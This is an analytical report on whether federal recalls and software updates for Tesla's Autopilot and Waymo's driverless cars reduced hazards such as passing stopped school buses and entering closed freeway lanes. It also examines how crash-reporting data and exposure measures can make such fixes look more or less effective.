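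For each of the five parts, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had predicted a percentage reduction in crashes, and how it had calculated the figure. A prediction made before release can be checked against the results. If Tesla had expected a 40% reduction and the data showed 5%, its engineers would have reason to reconsider their explanation of why drivers were crashing. For the updates outside the recall, NHTSA asked for both the expected and actual reductions. It did not ask Tesla for the actual reduction from the remedy, probably because it could estimate that from the crash and mileage data.

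NHTSA also asked how Tesla had validated each part using human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and whether it had run trials with human participants. An engineer can confirm at a desk that a warning appears in larger type, but finding out whether drivers look up sooner requires testing with drivers. The agency also requested a list of Tesla's human-factors jobs, including vacancies and positions that no longer existed.

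### Tesla's position and its critics

In its filings, Tesla treats the driver as the operator of the car, responsible for its movement at all times. On its page for owners, Tesla says the recalled cars are safe to drive, though misuse of Autosteer may raise the risk of a collision, and that neither the recall nor the remedy disables the feature. It says the new controls are meant to "further encourage" drivers to meet their responsibility. By that standard, the remedy succeeds if it gives drivers more reminders and stronger penalties, and a crash caused by someone who ignores them doesn't necessarily mean the software failed.

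NHTSA's findings imply a stricter standard. The agency had concluded that drivers' misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable and that the system's design contributed to it. If so, a remedy that issues more warnings has not removed the defect if just as many inattentive drivers still crash. Tesla and NHTSA differ mainly on this point, and more data alone would not resolve the disagreement.

Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, a report for the Associated Press, quoted Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". Koopman doubted that Tesla had done much analysis before making the changes, and asked how the one-pull setting could count as a remedy when drivers had to switch it on themselves. His objection to the setting is strong. But he also took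 NHTSA's letter as showing that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems, which went further than the evidence available in May 2024. NHTSA had reported reasons for doubt and was asking for the data that could confirm them.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said that once a car takes over the steering, people can face the road and still be "a million miles away" in their heads, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. If she is right, the remedy could make drivers look more attentive by Tesla's measures without preventing many crashes, even if every warning worked as designed. An analyst therefore could not use warning counts as a substitute for crash rates. The Associated Press asked Tesla for comment, but its report contained no reply.

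### What happened next

Tesla sent its first response on the due date. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla had requested confidential treatment for the entire response, so no public version is available. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla until August 28 to answer the questions about the design and testing of the five parts and about the updates outside the recall, because the agency was introducing a new system for uploading documents. When that system had technical problems, NHTSA gave Tesla until September 4 to submit the attachments about those updates.

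Tesla may have good commercial reasons to protect its engineering documents and internal messages, but there seems to be less reason to protect crashes per million Autopilot miles with and without the remedy. Without those figures, people outside Tesla and NHTSA can't do the comparison that the letter makes possible.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or a closing summary. If the query is still open, it has lasted more than 950 days, while the agency's target is 120 days. Experts told Krisher in 2024 that NHTSA could seek further changes, limit where Autopilot may operate, or make Tesla disable Autopilot until it was fixed. There is no public sign that NHTSA has done any of these through the query.

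In the meantime, Tesla has stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States. Autosteer had been standard for nearly seven years, according to Electrek (2026), but since January 2026 new cars have come with only the cruise control. Buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which cost $99 a month according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*. Electrek linked the decision to weak demand and profits. Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, thought it was more likely a response to California's threat to suspend Tesla's licences over misleading advertising. Neither explanation is evidence about whether the recall worked. It was also unclear at the time whether the change would affect existing owners, whose cars the query covers.

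In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded its investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs when something impairs its cameras' view. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impair visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, and NHTSA is gathering information on how well the new version works and which cars have received it.

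## Why did Waymo cars still pass school buses after the update?

The update probably fixed one of several problems that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses. In the best-documented case since then, the car stopped for the bus and drove on only after a remote worker wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. Investigators have not yet published conclusions about what caused the other cases.

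### From Atlanta to the recall query

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a school bus that was letting students off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus, extended. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and continued down the road past the bus's left side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the evaluation.

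| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation, PE25013 |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the update |
| November 20 | The Austin school district has counted 19 violations |
| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The Austin count reaches 24 |
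| January 23 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
| March | Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since this month |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles |

Much of the public evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where school bus cameras record vehicles that pass illegally. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a letter in which the school district's lawyer described a car passing a bus "while the student was still in the road".

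On November 24, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the district's 19 cases (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She asked whether Waymo had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo had finished installing the fix a week earlier. It decided on a recall on December 2, so every affected car already had the fix by the time the public heard of it.

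In December, Waymo tested its software on school buses during a data-collection session held jointly with the district. Its cars illegally passed Austin buses again on January 12 and January 14, the second of which was on a special-needs route. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, put the total at 24 violations, while Education Week (2026) reported 23.

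District officials said at least five violations happened after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo updated its cars gradually, so a car that passed a bus in mid-November may not have had the new software yet, but the gradual rollout can't explain the January cases.

NHTSA's recall query replaced its earlier investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also determine what caused the incidents that happened after the fix. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has not published the total.

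### What the update repaired

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. This is usually good driving, because a city bus can pull out from a stop more easily if the car beside it makes room.

The update made staying put for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. If Waymo diagnosed the fault correctly, this is a sensible repair. But Waymo's own account suggests that the fault was never the whole problem. In the recall report, which NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses with their stop arms extended. An increased rate suggests that cars had sometimes done this before the September release, presumably for other reasons. Removing the new fault would return the rate to its earlier level, which may not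 have been zero.

In December, Waymo told reporters only that a software issue had "contributed to" the incidents. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between September 25 and November 14. The Austin district had counted 19 violations by then, and Atlanta's schools recorded another six. Part of the gap may be violations that didn't lead to a citation, like the earliest case Waymo traced to the fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the bus. Other violations may have had a different cause.

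(That earliest case also happened on September 22, but Waymo did not say whether it was the one in Atlanta. The two descriptions differ, because the Atlanta car came to a stop first.)

NHTSA's investigation was broader than Waymo's recall. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before Waymo filed its recall report, NHTSA asked about every case of a car passing an extended stop arm or a school bus that was loading, unloading, getting ready to do either or just finishing, whatever the reason. The recall covers cars that yielded and then moved off too soon. NHTSA's count would therefore include a car that passed a bus it never recognised, even though that failure is outside the defect Waymo reported.

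### The car that asked for help

The NTSB investigates transport accidents and recommends safety improvements. Its preliminary account of January 12, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is the most detailed public description of a Waymo car passing a school bus after the update.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

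Waymo's remote assistance staff advise its cars when the software needs help. The Waymo car sent them the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, a fourth car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

Nothing in this account suggests that the car moved to get out of another vehicle's way, which is the behaviour Waymo had fixed. The software stopped the car and kept it there until the worker answered. But the software needed help to recognise signals that were plainly active, and the worker's one wrong answer was enough to send the car past a bus with its stop arms out. Waymo could address these weaknesses by improving recognition, training staff or changing what they see on their screens, or requiring a second check before a car passes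 anything that might be a school bus. Changing the software's order of priorities would not fix any of them. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In its December letter, sent 40 days before this incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain what role remote workers played around school buses and what criteria they or the software used to decide that a car could proceed.

Suppose that a fleet wrongly passes 100 school buses in one school term. In 70 cases the car moves off to clear the way, in 20 the software misses the bus's signals, and in 10 a remote worker gives a wrong answer. A perfect fix for the first fault would still leave 30 cases a term. The fleet would be much safer, but all 30 would involve cars that have the fix, and parents who saw videos of them would reasonably say that the cars still pass school buses.

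The fix could make another of the causes, mistakes by remote workers, more common. A car that used to set off by itself after a few seconds now waits, and it may send a request for help while it waits, which gives remote workers more chances to answer wrongly. There is no public evidence on whether this happened at Waymo, but the possibility is a reason to count incidents by cause as well as in total.

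The January 12 case shows that the remedy was incomplete if the defect was that cars pass stopped school buses, but it provides little evidence about the repair if the defect was only that cars started moving to avoid blocking other vehicles. Engineers need the narrower definition to check their diagnosis, but the wider one better describes the danger to a child crossing the road. NHTSA can examine both in a recall query.

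Waymo also said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That could be true, since five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, but driving better than humans would not prove that the update helped.

### Can NHTSA and Waymo both be right?

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claims that its cars' performance improved and that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. These claims may be consistent with NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix, mainly because the periods before and after the fix differ so much in length.

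Even if most of the incidents came after the update, the update could have helped a lot or not at all. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update. Nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened its query, including roughly 36 weeks of school. If most of the earlier incidents fell within those nine weeks, and the cars kept passing buses just as often, about four-fifths of all the incidents would have come after the update. If the weekly number had fallen by two-thirds, the share would still be 57%. Waymo was also adding cars, which would raise the number of incidents even if each car behaved better.

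Waymo's statement about citations supports the company less than it seems to. If it means that the incidents themselves stopped in March, then the majority that NHTSA places after the update must have happened in the roughly 15 school weeks between mid-November and the end of March. The weekly number in that period would then have been at most about 40% lower than before the update. On that reading, the November update did not end the problem, and a later change did, perhaps another software update or better answers from remote workers.

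The incidents may not have stopped, though. Waymo's cars could have passed school buses without being ticketed, since someone has to record the violation, report it and issue the ticket. They could also have met far fewer school buses, because the months since March include a long summer holiday.

To settle the matter, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update, as well as how many they passed. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is a much better measure of exposure than mileage. But it asked for one total per car, not separate totals by date or software version. Waymo could answer in full and still not give NHTSA enough to calculate a rate ratio (the rate of incidents after the fix divided by the rate before it). NHTSA can use the recall query to ask for the separate totals.

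### Closed freeways

Waymo's freeway recalls raise the same difficulty, because one hazard can have several causes. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

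Some Waymo cars did not yet have the software fix when the company resumed freeway driving. Waymo began installing the fix on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29. It may have returned only updated cars, which would have been easy because it owns its whole fleet, but it did not say so in its filing. Without that information, an analyst could not tell which version a car was running if it entered a closed lane on June 27.

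Waymo also changed more than the software. It made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, improved its procedures for avoiding planned closures, and gave remote workers more ability to help a car that had entered one. The remedy therefore depended partly on remote assistance, which had failed on East Oltorf Street.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that cars were entering closed lanes again in the autumn, with at least eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo made a further software change on November 6, and the article says three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later, which would be fairly strong evidence that the change was not enough. However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an entry by three cars on US Route 101 to November 5, the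 day before the change. If both reports describe the same three cars, their entry is not evidence of whether the change worked.

On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, and on November 19 it filed a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles by the count in Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). (The other recall filed that day concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, and Waymo had already completed that update.)

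The public evidence does not establish whether the same software fault was responsible for both the June and November recalls. Both concern cars driving into freeway lanes that workers have closed, and the stated causes of both include failure to recognise a closure. But the November recall includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover, and Waymo has described the recent cases as arising in unusual circumstances.

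For the fifth-generation cars, this distinction should not matter much. Waymo had defined the June defect broadly, as a risk that cars would enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. A fifth-generation car that did this in October did so despite having the remedy. These incidents show that the June remedy did not eliminate the hazard, but we can't tell from them whether it had any effect, because Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars encountered and avoided.

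### What an operating restriction can prove

An operating restriction leaves the fault in the software but keeps the cars away from situations where it is dangerous. Waymo's flood recall is an example. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

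This was a quick and reasonable precaution, but it did not change how the cars responded to deep water. If a water main had burst on a fast road on a dry day, a Waymo car would presumably still have slowed down and driven into the water.

A restriction can work before anyone understands the fault. A car that stays off the freeway will not enter a closed freeway lane, whether the fault is in its cameras, priorities or maps. A restriction is also easy to check, because the company's location records would show whether any car broke it. With a software fix, the engineers have to find the right cause, and the evidence that they did may take months to arrive.

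A restriction provides no evidence that the software has improved, because a fleet that drives no freeway miles will have no freeway incidents and its freeway incident rate is undefined. The software is tested when the restriction ends. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes within a month of its April restriction, and again in the autumn, after freeway driving had resumed in June.

Restrictions reduce the company's business and lengthen its passengers' trips. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* suggested that a long absence from freeways could drive away commuters who didn't want slower rides. Restrictions may also move risk elsewhere, because a trip that avoids the freeway uses city streets, which have more pedestrians and, on weekday mornings, more school buses.

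Waymo restricted its cars in the flood and freeway cases but not for school buses. The Austin and Atlanta districts had asked it not to offer rides while students were travelling to and from school, but in December Waymo said it would not suspend service, Axios reported. A restriction would have kept the car off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on January 12 without anyone having to foresee that a remote worker would give the wrong answer. Waymo would have lost rides at busy times of day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. It would also have collected less evidence about whether the update worked. Even so, the districts had the better argument in December, because the violations were recent, the fix was only weeks old, and a restriction of a few hours a day could have ended once Waymo had shown that its cars reliably stopped for buses.

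California has now made Waymo's return to freeways depend on evidence of that kind. Waymo went back to freeways in June on its own judgement. The DMV's restriction will stay until Waymo proves that it has fixed the problems, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the company, unlike the federal recall process. The restriction also makes the proof harder to produce because it covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing as well as its passenger service, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes. Without driverless miles on California's freeways, Waymo will have to use simulation, closed courses, or cars with a person ready to take over.

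## Which data count the harm, and what do they miss?

An incident rate requires a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, and no U.S. federal database contains both for driverless cars or driver-assistance systems. Carmakers, owners, police officers, insurers and school districts each record part of the harm, usually for purposes other than judging software fixes. If their records omit crashes after an update, or miles driven before it, the update will look better than it is. In 2017, NHTSA left out miles driven before an update when it reported that Tesla crashes had fallen by almost 40%.

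### Crash reports to NHTSA

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes under a Standing General Order. The order names 106 companies that make or operate automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough. It must act on any information it receives, including news stories and unverified customer claims.

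NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) set the current thresholds, which took effect on June 16, 2025:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report unless the row above applies |
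| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report monthly | No report |
| Less damage | Report monthly if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

Under the earlier versions, robotaxi companies had to report almost any physical contact. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They judged 78% of the crashes too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. The automated vehicle was standing still in 429 of the 736 crashes.

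The 2025 amendment removed many such cases, because NHTSA chose the new limits partly to filter out bumps in which another vehicle hits a stationary car. If a robotaxi company had released an update in June 2025, it would probably have reported fewer crashes afterwards even if the update did nothing. Waymo (2025) recorded the rule change in the release notes for its crash data. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting only crashes that both versions of the rule cover, such as those in which an airbag inflated.

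Reports about driver-assistance systems can miss crashes entirely. Private owners drive most of these cars, and the maker may never learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner gets in touch. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a maker whose cars send back a lot of data may report more crashes than another maker simply because it learns of more of them.

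People outside NHTSA also have trouble telling whether a crashed car had the fix. The public files give the month of each crash but not the day, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the description of what happened. Waymo was installing its school-bus update in November 2025, so a crash dated only to that month could have happened before or after the car received the update. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla regularly withholds details of its crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

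The order also covers only crashes. If a driverless car passes a school bus with its stop arm out and hits nothing, the operator does not have to report it. The senators asked NHTSA to require reports of such violations and of mileage. NHTSA had turned down similar proposals a month earlier, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, and said it could ask for mileage once it was investigating a company.

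NHTSA also argued that wider reporting would burden companies. That is a reasonable objection to reporting near-misses, which are numerous and hard to define, but a weak one to reporting mileage. IIHS (2026) had asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by city, which a robotaxi company can easily total.

### Other ways to count incidents

NHTSA also reads complaints from vehicle owners. These can reveal failed repairs, as well as faults that have not yet caused a crash. But owners complain only about what they notice. When NHTSA opened its query into Tesla's Autopilot remedy, it had 20 crashes and no complaints. A robotaxi has no private owner, so any complaint must come from a passenger or a bystander. A recall may prompt more complaints by telling owners what to look for.

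Police reports cover every make of car and are the main record of how often human drivers crash. They usually leave out crashes on private property, and NHTSA estimates that people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. The damage threshold for reporting a crash also varies by state, from $300 in Arizona to $1,000 in California and Texas. If a company released an update while moving cars from Phoenix to Los Angeles, its police-reported crashes per mile could fall just because the threshold is higher. Police officers are also unlikely to know which software version a car was running.

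Insurance claims include some crashes that drivers never report to the police, but outside researchers often can't get the data, or can get it only for particular places and periods. Claims also miss crashes that do too little damage for the owner to claim. If a fix makes cars brake earlier, more crashes may fall into this group, and the number of claims would then fall faster than the number of crashes. Making crashes less severe is a benefit, but a different one from preventing them.

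Telemetry, the data a car sends back to its maker, can include the exact time of a crash and the software version. But a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it, and the senators cited reports that this had happened in several fatal Tesla crashes.

The maker also decides which of these crashes to include in its own statistics. According to the senators, Tesla counts a crash as involving Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. Suppose an update makes the system shut itself off sooner when the driver looks away, and a car crashes ten seconds after the shutoff. Tesla would leave out this crash, which NHTSA's order covers, so the update could lower Tesla's count without preventing any crashes.

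School bus cameras, like those in Austin, operate independently of the carmaker and record illegal passes whether or not anyone crashes. A district without cameras may record few violations even if the cars behave just as badly there. If a district puts cameras on more of its buses after a fix, the count can rise even though the cars have improved. The count can also fall while the cars get worse, if the company moves them into districts without cameras.

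### Choosing a measure of exposure

Miles driven with the system on are a sensible measure of exposure to a fault that could appear at any moment. Total mileage is a worse measure for a driver-assistance system, because people may drive much of that distance with the system off.

Few companies publish either figure. Waymo is the exception among robotaxi companies, and its mileage has grown so quickly that raw counts can mislead. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024, and Waymo put the total at 271.3 million by June 2026.

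The kind of road matters too. Federal statistics divide human driving by class of road, so a researcher can leave freeways out of both sides of a comparison. Finer divisions, such as by speed limit, are harder. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human crashes, 48% happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's cars may do relatively badly on slow streets, or they may just drive on them more, and nobody outside the company can tell which without mileage by speed limit.

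When a fault appears only in a particular situation, it is best to divide the number of failures by the number of times the cars meet that situation, but the cars' own logs may not count those encounters reliably. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses in a term. Cameras on the buses record 20 illegal passes, but the cars' software recognises only 800 of the buses, so the company divides 20 by 800 and reports a rate of 2.5%. An update then improves recognition. The next term, the software logs all 1,000 buses, but the cars still illegally pass 20 of them because of another fault. The reported rate falls to 2%, although the children are in as much danger as before.

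An analyst could get a more reliable count by matching the cars' location records with the buses' routes and stop times.

### The 40% claim about Autosteer

Many Teslas received Autosteer as a software update after people had already been driving them, so NHTSA could compare crash rates before and after installation. In January 2017, when it closed an investigation that followed a fatal crash in Florida, NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated had fallen by almost 40%. According to Electrek, the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla promoted the finding.

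NHTSA did not publish the crash or mileage totals behind these rates. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data-analysis company in Maryland, requested them in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA argued that releasing the data could harm Tesla's business, but the government released them in November 2018, after a court ruled against it. The company published its reanalysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

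The data covered 43,781 cars. They had 86 crashes in which an airbag deployed in 64.8 million recorded miles before Autosteer was installed, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterward. These figures give the rates NHTSA had announced. But calculating those rates requires each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had asked Tesla for that mileage, and Tesla apparently supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it. The two readings were the same for only 5,714 cars. For the rest, one or both readings were missing, or the car had been driven between them.

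| Mileage records | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings before and after, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

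(The other 135 cars had various further gaps and make little difference to the result.)

NHTSA counted unknown mileage as zero. Its crash rate for the period before Autosteer includes 18 crashes in cars for which it counted no miles in that period, which raised the rate. Without the two groups of cars that had no counted miles before Autosteer, the apparent fall in the crash rate shrinks from 39% to about 11%.

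The cars with a gap between their mileage readings drove about 58 million miles in those gaps, more than twice the mileage NHTSA counted for them before installation. Their crash rate after getting Autosteer rose by about 60% if they drove all of those miles beforehand, and fell by about 77% if they drove them all afterwards. Quality Control Systems found that most of the gap miles belonged to cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer, so leaving those miles out probably inflated the earlier rate more than the later one.

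Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. That is the opposite of NHTSA's finding, but it isn't good evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. These were only 13% of the cars, and they may have differed from the others. Quality Control Systems said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. In its own statistical model, cars with more miles were, oddly, less likely to have had an airbag crash.

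The data are also biased against Autosteer. If a car was wrecked before it could receive Autosteer, its crash would be missing from the "before" count, whereas a crash that wrecked a car after installation would still be included. Of the 86 cars that had crashed before getting Autosteer, 83 went on to drive with it, which is surprisingly many, since a crash that sets off an airbag can easily write off a car.

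NHTSA's comparison would have been weak even with complete mileage data. Its crash rates covered all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. Some of the early miles also came before Tesla had enabled other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. NHTSA did not ask for crash rates in the same models without Autopilot, which would have given it a natural comparison group.

Insurance claims suggested a smaller benefit. Quality Control Systems cites a 2018 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims. The institute found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

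By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". Autocar Pro's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report* says that after the reanalysis came out, NHTSA said it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Tesla did not publicly object when the government released the data. Since 2016 it had called the evidence "unequivocal" that Autopilot, with a driver supervising, was safer than manual driving. Nobody can tell from these data whether crashes became more or less common after Autosteer. For the later Autopilot recall, NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla for installation dates and for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which should prevent the same mistake if Tesla's records are complete.

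### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Robotaxi safety studies usually ask whether the cars crash less often than human drivers in the same places. Researchers can't simply compare the two groups' crash counts, because robotaxi companies have had to report scrapes that most human drivers would ignore.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports made under NHTSA's order. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved a human driving, or were not crashes, along with two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had been an ordinary one without expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which makes the robotaxis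 look less safe.

This left 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. The researchers compared these with police-reported crashes and mileage for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, where Waymo was not yet running driverless cars. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The gap was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, but Waymo's was based on just two crashes.

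Waymo instead compares outcomes that leave less room for differing definitions, such as injuries and inflated airbags. It raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By this method, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers through June 2026. The IIHS study depends on subjective judgements, Waymo's comparison depends on the company's own corrections, and both rely on Waymo's mileage figures. But the two methods have different weaknesses and both find a large difference, so Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than human drivers on ordinary streets.

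Comparing crashes that are defined differently can exaggerate a difference in safety. According to the senators' letter, Tesla promoted Full Self-Driving by comparing its own figures for crashes in which an airbag inflated with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many towed cars have not had an airbag inflate, so human drivers would look worse in that comparison even if they crashed just as often.

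### A good crash record and a single defect

Waymo's low crash rate is not evidence that it fixed its school-bus fault, because the fault had led to no reported collisions. The company's figures through June 2026 show 82% fewer injury crashes, even though they include the months when its cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin.

A defect that hurts people can also be too rare to noticeably change the total. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars had been in about 180 such crashes by June 2026. A fault that injured someone once every 50 million miles would account for about five of them. Fixing it completely would lower the overall rate by around 3%, and a month of slightly lighter traffic could do the same.

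Judging an update requires comparing the new software with the old on the same kinds of road, not with human drivers. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it also provides no evidence about whether its freeway fixes worked.

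## What else can make incidents fall after an update?

Even if an update does nothing, reported incidents can fall after it because news coverage has faded, drivers have stopped using the feature, the season has changed or a run of bad luck has ended. The best way to rule out these causes is to compare products that have the update with similar ones that don't have it yet, over the same weeks.

### Unexpected braking in Teslas

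On June 29, 2026, NHTSA closed PE22002, a four-year investigation into Teslas that braked for no visible reason while their driver-assistance systems were on, which drivers call phantom braking. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), a car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many complaints described sunny weather with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

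Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem, in February and March 2022. Owners' complaints to NHTSA later fell almost to nothing:

| Period | New complaints | Approximate number per week |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2021 | 99 | 3 |
| January 1 to February 16, 2022 | 215 | 33 |
| February 17, 2022 to the end of 2023 | 801 | 8 |
| 2024 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 19 | 0.4 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 | 0.1 |

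(The 801 is what remains of the 1,182 complaints in NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) after subtracting the other periods.)

The timing of the fall from 33 complaints a week to less than one does not fit well with the updates having caused it. NHTSA had 354 complaints when it opened the investigation on February 16, 2022 (*ODI Resume*, NHTSA, 2022), and 758 when it wrote to Tesla on May 4 (NHTSA, 2022). Complaints therefore arrived at about 37 a week during the eleven weeks in which Tesla was releasing the updates or had just released them. (The February figure is higher than the table implies because NHTSA's final list leaves out some of the early complaints.) Concluding from those weeks alone that the updates made the braking worse would be as unreliable as crediting them with the fall.

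Complaints about phantom braking in Teslas rose with news coverage. Owners filed 34 complaints in 22 months and then 107 in the next three, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022). After the Washington Post reported on the increase in early February 2022, owners filed about 250 more in two weeks, a jump from about 8 a week to 125. It is very unlikely that the cars had started braking 15 times as often. NHTSA also noted that complaints coincided with publicity, including a recall, media reports and the opening of its own investigation.

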